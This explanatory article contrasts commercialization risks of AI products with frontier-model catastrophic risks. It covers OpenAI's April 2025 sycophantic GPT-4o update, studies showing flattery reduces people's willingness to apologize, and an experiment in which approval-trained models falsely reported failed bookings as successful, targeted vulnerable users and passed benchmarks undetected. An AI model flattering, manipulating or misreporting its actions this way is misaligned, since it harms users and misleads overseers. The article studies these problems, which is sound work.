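# Commercialization risks of AI products and how they differ from the catastrophic risks of frontier models

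## What commercialization risk means and what the frontier-model framing covers

A commercialization risk is a risk of harm from how a company designs, prices, promotes or releases an AI product to earn money or win market share. Examples include chatbots that flatter their users, companion apps that keep lonely people talking, and advertisements inside answers. Much of the work on AI governance since 2023 instead concerns the catastrophic risks of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Catastrophic risks are risks of mass death, very large damage or lasting loss of human control. For example, a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a huge cyberattack, or it could escape human control. A test for weapons knowledge will not detect flattery, but the two kinds of risk can overlap, because "commercialization" refers to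 a cause of harm and "catastrophic" refers to its size. One event could be both if, for instance, a company skipped a weapons test to beat a rival to market.

### From a model to a product

A hypothetical company building a study assistant for secondary-school students starts with a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the company trains it further. Paid raters compare pairs of answers, or users click a thumbs-up button, and the company turns these judgments into a reward signal, a score for each answer. Training then makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. If students rate praise above correction, the model will drift toward praise, even if no one at the company wanted that. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency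 to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

Before a student can buy this model, the company has to write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, add a memory of past sessions and a filter for unwanted content, build an app with notifications, and set a price. Deployment is the stage at which the model is in use inside such a product. Each added part can change what the student gets, so two products built on the same model can carry quite different risks. For example, Strauss, Moure and colleagues point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that a developer's own chatbot may have guardrails that are absent when another firm reaches the same model through an API, the programming interface through which software companies rent access.

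After launch, the company runs A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the product and compare their behavior. Suppose half the students get version A, which corrects their essays bluntly, and the other half get version B, which opens with praise and sends a reminder every evening. The company then looks at engagement metrics, which measure how much people use the product, such as the share who return the next day. If 40 percent return to version A and 46 percent to version B, the team will probably ship version B. Students may also have learned more with version B, since those who come back get more practice, but nobody has measured that. Outsiders know even less, because firms log prompts, errors and engagement in detail but seldom release the data, according to Strauss and colleagues.

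### The 2024 definition and the economics behind it

The idea has a short published history. In *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing*, O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) described a class of risk that comes from a mismatch between a company's incentive to profit from its AI model in a particular way and society's interest in how the company deploys that model and makes money from it. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, and Ilan Strauss, an economist, wrote the essay with the economist Mariana Mazzucato and the researcher Rufus Rock.

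Their boldest claim is that such risks are "generally knowable in advance". David Collingridge argued that attempts to predict the dangers of a new technology are bound to fail, and they largely agree with him about technical matters. They note that ten years before the first reactor, Einstein saw no sign that anyone would ever obtain nuclear energy. But they think the effects of incentives are predictable, because firms have always exploited scarce resources under their control. Search engines, social networks and online shops first used their algorithms to serve users, then turned them toward profit as growth slowed. Their main evidence is their own study of advertising in Amazon's product search, whose conclusions Amazon disputes.

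The claim is more convincing about the direction of a harm than about its form. Knowing that a company depends on subscriptions is enough to predict pressure to keep subscribers, but hardly enough to predict which feature would hurt which users, or how badly. The historical evidence also covers only platforms that turned against their users, and a fair test of foresight would need to include platforms that did not. O'Reilly and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, accept that unusually high returns can be a just reward for innovation. They object when a firm degrades its service to collect more from people who depend on it.

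Economists analyze this kind of mismatch using the concept of an external cost, which is a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller, so neither has to count it when they make a deal. Suppose the study assistant could take three forms, with these invented values in dollars per student per month.

| Design | Company's profit | Benefit to the student | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
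| Answers the question and stops | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Adds one weekly reminder | 5 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Adds constant praise and daily streaks | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The cost to others might be the hours that parents and teachers spend repairing weak work the assistant had praised. Without intervention, the company picks praise and streaks, which earns the largest profit, 8 dollars. Students and others together would gain most from the weekly reminder, which leaves them with 9 dollars, compared with 8 for the bare design and nothing for praise and streaks. The reminder also gives the highest total when profit is included. If a law charged the company for the cost to others, its profits from the three designs would become 3, 4 and 2 dollars, and the reminder would be the most profitable, at 4.

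Students bear part of the harm in the table, since they get 6 dollars of benefit from the streaks and could have had 10. An argument based only on external costs does not cover that loss. In an idealized competitive market, students would leave for a better product. Here they may stay because praise feels like progress, or because a rival app would not have their saved sessions. The weekly reminder is also meant to raise engagement, and it is the best of the three designs, so rising engagement does not prove harm.

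### One research group's term

In July 2024 the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a research organization in New York, announced a program led by O'Reilly and Strauss to pursue the argument. According to SSRC's *Launching the AI Disclosures Project* (2024), the program aims to develop good practice for what firms disclose about their use of AI models. The project criticizes existing governance for concentrating on the capabilities of models, bad actors and the security of sensitive fields, and for giving too little attention to competition for profit and market share. SSRC says this competition could cause harm by leading companies to rush to gain scale while the market is young, exploit their market power once the market has matured, or identify a risk correctly but spend too little on countering it.

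Under the proposed remedy, AI companies would follow common reporting rules, as listed companies do for their finances. These "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" would cover the metrics companies use to run their products. O'Reilly, quoted in Social Science Space's *New SSRC Project Aims to Develop AI Principles for Private Sector* (2024), complains that disclosures now appear haphazardly in research papers, earnings calls and whistleblowers' accounts, so nobody can compare one year with another.

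By October 2025, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, require companies to report AI incidents as they happen and discuss AI risks in their annual reports. Companies would have to disclose what is material, which Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, explain as any effect of AI on a company's business, customers or profits that would matter to an investor. They prefer this test to capability thresholds. However, it leaves a gap because external costs are by definition missing from a company's accounts until a lawsuit, a regulator or a scandal puts them there, and investors may have little reason to ask about them before then.

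Few people outside this group use the term "commercialization risk". The group wrote about "economic risks" in 2024 and listed "commercialization risks" as a keyword of its 2025 audit of 1,178 research papers. Consumer lawyers and regulators use the term "consumer harm", which covers injury or deception of buyers regardless of the technology. In AI policy debates, people often contrast "present harms" with feared future ones. Present harms include biased hiring software and other harms that need not come from a pursuit of profit. "Dark patterns" are interface designs, such as a cancel button hidden four menus deep, that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Each of these terms overlaps with commercialization risk, but none specifies that a commercial decision caused the harm.

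### The frontier-model framing

The frontier-model framing is an approach to governance that treats risk as coming from what the most capable models can do, with testing mainly before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) was an early full statement of this approach, written by 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The harms described in the paper included non-experts gaining new biological or chemical weapons, personalized disinformation, catastrophic cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception.

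Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating the model itself, and not only its uses. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. Regulators can identify users such as hospitals and police forces and set rules for them, but a general-purpose model also reaches people nobody foresaw, including criminals. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that oversight has to begin during development and continue after release.

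They also sketched how assessed risk might determine what a developer may do, from release without special restrictions to no release. Their example for the lowest tier is a chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology. The study assistant would pose a similar level of risk. Other laws might apply to such a product, but frontier regulation would add no rules and would not address the choice between versions A and B.

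This limit of scope was deliberate. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention, and that frontier regulation should be one part of a wider set of policies. They mentioned the external costs of innovation in their opening pages, and warned that evaluating a model's capabilities is not enough without attention to the institutions and incentives around it. The AI Disclosures Project's criticism therefore applies less to the paper than to the tools developers later built.

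The main tool is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and states the safeguards each threshold requires. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of those policies used capability thresholds. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some policies cover other risks, such as outputs that lead to illegal discrimination (Cohere) and unlawful discrimination at scale (NVIDIA).

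OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how test results lead to safeguards. OpenAI first writes a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then uses the threat model to set thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests its models for that ability before release, and it may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards against misuse are in place. At the next level, "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development.

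OpenAI applied this procedure to a cybersecurity case in August 2026, when it said after preliminary tests of an upcoming model called Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level. It responded with isolated test environments and tighter network access, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The details may change, but the 2025 version shows what kind of harm such a policy covers.

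OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible path to severe harm, the capability can be measured, the harm would exceed the severity line, the outcome was impossible with earlier tools, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Suppose the flattering study assistant cost each of 50 million students 100 dollars a year in lost learning. The total would be 5 billion dollars a year, far below the line, and the harm would build up slowly and stop when the company changed the product, so it would fail at least two of the criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that the bar is high. It says it wants the gravest risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. Legislators set their own thresholds, as California did in 2025.

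### Three tests for a commercialization risk

Almost every widely used AI system is a commercial product, so without a limit the definition would cover every fault of every chatbot. A harm counts as a commercialization risk when a commercial decision contributed to it and a safer design was available at the time but would have reduced the company's revenue, growth or speed. If no safer design was available, the harm reflects the limits of the technology. If one was available and would have reduced none of these, the company had no commercial reason to reject it and was probably careless or badly informed.

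Version B of the study assistant is a clear case of commercialization risk if the company's records show that a pilot had linked the praise to undetected mistakes. The team made a commercial decision when it chose the version by its return rate. Version A was ready to ship, but choosing it would have meant losing six percentage points of returning students and, as a result, some subscriptions.

An honest factual error is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant tells a student that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1658, ten years too late, and the student loses a mark. A free assistant from a university could make the same mistake. If all models of the time make such errors at about the same rate, no safer design was available and the harm is technical. But if the company tried a version that looks up dates before answering, found that it halved the errors but doubled the cost of each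 answer, and dropped it to protect its margin, the same error would pass all three tests. It might also pass if the company had trained the model to sound certain because users rated hesitant answers lower.

The wrong answer alone therefore does not show whether the cause was commercial. That also depends on what the company could have built and why it chose otherwise. The evidence is usually in internal messages and trial results, and without it a commercial cause may be plausible but is not established. Even when a harm passes the tests, that does not prove the company chose wrongly. In the table above, the design that stops after each answer makes no one else worse off, but students would still be better off with the weekly reminder.

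## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained right away that the chatbot praised nearly everything they told it. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

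OpenAI explained the update twice within days, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That November, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. OpenAI's account and the Times's agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on how clear a warning the company had.

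### How user approval entered the reward

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year, each combining many small changes to training. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers. According to OpenAI, these signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on the weight of each signal.

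The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on quality and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer's total is 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*, or 0.9 − 0.5*w*. The flattering answer's total is 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, or 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 4/9, so the flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than about 44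 percent of the weight.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 38% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 46% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Engineers who test changes one at a time could miss this. Suppose approval starts with 30 percent of the weight and two separate changes would each add eight points. Either change alone raises it to 38 percent, and training still favors the candid answer, but both together raise it to 46 percent, and training starts to favor flattery. OpenAI gave a similar early assessment of its own update: each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have tipped the model toward flattery. OpenAI did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how close earlier versions had come to that point.

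In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user knows within seconds whether an answer is pleasant, but may need a year to find out that a business plan it praised was bad. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

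### The decision to launch

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the candidate model on fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk with it, ran safety tests, and then offered it to a small number of users in an A/B test. In April, OpenAI says, the test questions gave generally good results and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behavior and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update because of the favorable results, despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

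The A/B test was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. In such tests OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model to get positive feedback of this kind. A good score showed that the training had worked, but not that positive feedback was a good goal.

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. For models that might be at the frontier, OpenAI also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as its Preparedness Framework requires. But ChatGPT's flattery in April involved neither a malicious user nor a new dangerous capability. OpenAI did consider ordinary users when it tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

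Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times that OpenAI engineers built many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four unnamed employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

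OpenAI's account differs on this last point. The company says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the model's tone and style. It also admits to having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the Slack channel may have been part of that wider discussion. If the employees are right, the people who approved the launch could have known what made the testers uneasy, whereas on OpenAI's account they had only a vague impression to weigh against good numbers.

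The claim that HH brought people back more often rests on the four unnamed employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, which was controversial among staff at the time. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests but gives no result for the April update.

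OpenAI defends its interest in such figures as a concern for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals and tracks whether they return because that shows the product is useful. This is a fair point, since people tend to drop tools that do not help them. But a return rate counts both people who came back because an answer solved their problem and people who came back for the praise, and HH apparently did well on that measure.

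The update appears to count as a commercialization risk under the three tests set out earlier, which don't require that anyone intended to flatter users. OpenAI made a commercial decision when it released a new version of a product because users liked it. A less flattering alternative was available, since the company could have held the update back for more work. That would have taken time and, if the four employees are right, lost the company some daily users. OpenAI says the behavior was unintended, which is plausible given how the reward signals combined.

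### The rollback and the growth target

OpenAI spent the weekend after the launch monitoring early use. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses".

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, which included both GG and HH. The reporters say OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was therefore the default again during a spring and summer when some users had mental health crises that later led to lawsuits.

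This choice may be better evidence of the incentives than the launch of HH. HH flattered users so heavily that they mocked it in public, and the embarrassment gave OpenAI a commercial reason to act within days. Milder flattery drew no such outcry and came with improvements that customers wanted, so the same market pressure gave OpenAI a reason to keep it.

OpenAI also promised to change how it reviews launches. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises address the failure in April, when OpenAI put favorable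 metrics ahead of testers' impressions, but OpenAI still decides what to release, under the same competitive pressure.

The planned change to training is harder to assess. OpenAI said it would keep using feedback but weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when flattery leads to a disappointment the user notices, such as a failed business. It would help less with users who never trace a loss to the chatbot, or who keep enjoying the praise.

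In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold. Two months later, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. Six months after the rollback, managers were again measuring the product by daily use and had identified the safer model's lack of appeal as a business problem. The target alone does not show that OpenAI gave up any safeguard, because the company could pursue it in harmless ways, such as giving faster answers.

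### What flattering answers do to people

Flattery becomes a commercial problem if people like it and it also harms them, because competition would soon remove flattery that only annoyed people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people both like flattery and are harmed by it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than humans. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. When users described harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time. The rates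 for harmful acts and for general requests for advice exclude the many answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. The GPT-4o they tested was a November 2024 version, according to their preprint (2025), so the tendency predates the April update. It is also not confined to OpenAI's models.

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had found them at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

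People who got the flattering replies were more convinced that they were in the right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined conflicts and by 25 percent in the live chat. They were also 28, 21 and 10 percent less willing, respectively, to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of participants who got flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who got critical ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect. A more machine-like tone did not reduce the effect either.

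The same participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In both the live chat and one of the imagined settings, they were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the system again. A company that chooses its models by user ratings and return visits would therefore tend to choose the ones that made people less willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and propose that regulators require audits of models' behavior before release.

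The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore compared approving replies with disapproving ones, and part of the measured gap may come from the disapproval. This matters most in the live chat, where the real conflicts were ambiguous and the critical chatbot had instructions to find the user at fault whatever had happened. Some of the people it persuaded to apologize may have had little to apologize for. The imagined conflicts did have an independent verdict, though it came from one online community. The experiments also measured what people intended right after a single exchange, not what they did later.

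### What training on approval can produce

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, examined what happens when developers train a model directly on users' approval. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. A second model played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model on the feedback, and used the newly trained model in the next round.

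The researchers built four settings. In the first, a user in a therapy-like conversation wanted approval for something harmful, such as drug use. In the second, the model had to book a ticket with a tool whose failure the user could not see. The other two involved advice on risky choices and conversations about politics. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the drug use, claim that the booking had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agree with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family developed similar behavior.

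The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only 2 percent reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize the 2 percent from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate answers. This happened even when the descriptions did not say that the user was gullible.

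An A/B test would struggle to catch this. Suppose 98 percent of users give a thumbs-up 70 percent of the time, both before and after an update. The other 2 percent go from 50 to 90 percent because the new version encourages their worst ideas. The overall rate rises from 69.6 to 70.4 percent, so the harm looks like a small improvement. In the experiment, public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the harm too, giving the manipulative models about the same scores as the original.

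Two remedies gave mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, filtering led the model to stop falsely claiming success and start talking users out of the trip, which is harder to spot.

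Williams and colleagues ran their experiment in simulation, with no real users and with feedback they designed to be exploitable. They call their setup for risky advice unrealistic. OpenAI also combined its thumbs signal with several others, whereas the model in the experiment learned mainly from approval. The experiment shows that training on user approval can lead a model to single out vulnerable people without anyone intending it, and that checks based on averages are a poor defense. It does not show that ChatGPT did this in April 2025. OpenAI caught the problem with HH quickly because nearly everyone could see the flattery.

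### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Overt flattery appears to have declined since GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models and scored the intensity of praise and sycophancy. In ChatGPT, the average score fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5 (reported in Klem and Peters, 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*).

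Subtler forms of sycophancy are still common. Klem and Peters gave four current products 1,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault. They recorded whether each answer validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing. They also presented 1,000 other conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model told both parties they were not at fault. Unlike most researchers, they tested the consumer apps as well as the API. The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

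| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

In three of the four products, the consumer app was more sycophantic than the same company's API. DeepSeek's app was less sycophantic than its API, mainly because it was much less likely to tell both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault (43 percent versus 82 percent). A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96 percent of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on the API, so the published figures may understate the sycophancy that users of most apps encounter.

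Klem and Peters suggest that companies' instructions to make the apps warm and supportive may explain the difference, but they could not see those instructions or test them separately. Their totals also include behavior that is sometimes just polite, such as criticizing gently. It is harder to excuse telling both sides in a quarrel that they are right, which ChatGPT did 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API.

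A simpler experiment suggests that companies have trained against some forms of sycophancy and missed others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about everyday choices, such as a cat's name. Some prompts asked neutrally whether Luna was the better choice, while others said it was and added "right?". Several older models agreed slightly more often when the user sought agreement. Most newer ones agreed less often, by 28 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

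But the resistance depended on the wording. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Replacing "right?" with a hesitant "maybe?" also greatly increased agreement. A sycophancy test that always used "right?" would therefore make newer models appear to have overcome the problem, even though they still gave way to a user who stated a preference plainly. Parikh notes that one developer documented a change in its training objective after the GPT-4o incident, but he does not claim that this caused the shift. Agreeing about a cat's name is harmless. The experiment measures how easily a user's wishes change a model's answer, and the harm depends on what the question is about.

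### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, many users reacted as if they had lost someone. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a model that felt like "a friend of my heart". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later explained that some of them had asked for more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models.

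In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure may understate demand, because free users could no longer select it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so even 0.1 percent could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

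A petition to keep GPT-4o drew more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which cited Wired. Users in China, who reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks because the government blocks it, wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank. Others threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and one user quoted in Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* credited the model with a "renewed will to live". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users who tried to build their own copies.

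Emotional attachment seems to explain only part of the protest. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the first removal. According to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, about a third described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 percent as a companion. Most did neither. Many users in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) complained about practical losses. They had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and OpenAI had removed it without warning. In a larger set of posts from the #keep4o campaign, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted 8,548 about experiences with the model and 8,787 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

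One researcher, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), sees the attachment itself as a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This worry has some support, since OpenAI reversed a decision in August 2025 under pressure from paying customers. But people also protest when a company withdraws a good word processor, and it is unclear from the posts how much of the loyalty came from flattery and how much from qualities such as humor or skill at fiction. Whatever the reason, once a group of subscribers preferred GPT-4o, OpenAI risked losing their fees by replacing it with a less validating model.

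The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026. By then OpenAI had scheduled the model's oldest API version for removal on October 23, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the web trade site Digital Matters, says GPT-4o will leave the API on January 14, 2027. One campaigner has proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that others can run it. He argues that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to offer but too valuable to release. Publishing the weights would meet the complaints of people who built their work around GPT-4o, but OpenAI would be unable to roll back those copies.

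## Companion chatbots designed to keep users talking

OpenAI employees were arguing about attachment to chatbots five years before users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. In 2020 the company rented its language model to outside developers, including the maker of Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend. Artem Rodichev, who was then Replika's head of AI, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common.

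After Replika boomed during the pandemic, OpenAI's safety and policy researchers looked into it and saw signs of troubling dependence when it began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, one of the researchers, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

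Krueger and others argued in memos and on Slack that letting Replika use the model was risky. Other employees thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark fits the claim by O'Reilly and colleagues that commercial risks can be known in advance, although she was studying a product already on sale, which is easier than predicting harm from incentives alone.

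### How companion apps earn money

A companion chatbot is one that people use for an ongoing personal or romantic relationship. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six such apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras. Sessions on many companion apps last as long as those on gaming platforms, but the apps lose a large share of their users over time.

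Keeping users a little longer can be worth a lot to a companion app. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app charges 10 dollars a month and 20 percent of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays five months and pays 50 dollars. If a new feature cuts cancellations to 15 percent, the average subscriber stays 6.7 months and pays 67 dollars, a third more. Advertising rewards minutes of use more directly. A flat subscription mainly rewards renewal, because each extra reply adds to the company's computing bill without bringing in more money. But a user who talks every day is probably less likely to cancel.

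Several design choices can encourage people to stay. The character persists between conversations, so users return to someone in particular. Replika offers a single companion "who cares", while Character.AI advertises millions of user-made characters. Memory lets the chatbot ask how yesterday's job interview went, but it also makes leaving harder. *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* (Tom's Guide, 2026) mentions a user whose conversations went back about two years. Users can export their conversations, but they may not be able to load them into a rival app or get the same character back.

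An app can also message users first, for example with an evening notification saying that the companion has been thinking about them. It can charge for intimacy, as Replika did, so users pay where their attachment is likely to be strongest. These features have obvious commercial value, but it is harder to tell how much each one increases use. De Freitas and colleagues tested a feature that is easier to isolate, the chatbot's reply when a user says goodbye.

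### Replies that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues analyzed three sets of conversations and found that between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations included a farewell, with the share exceeding half among some of the longest ones. A farewell signals to the app that it is about to lose the user's attention.

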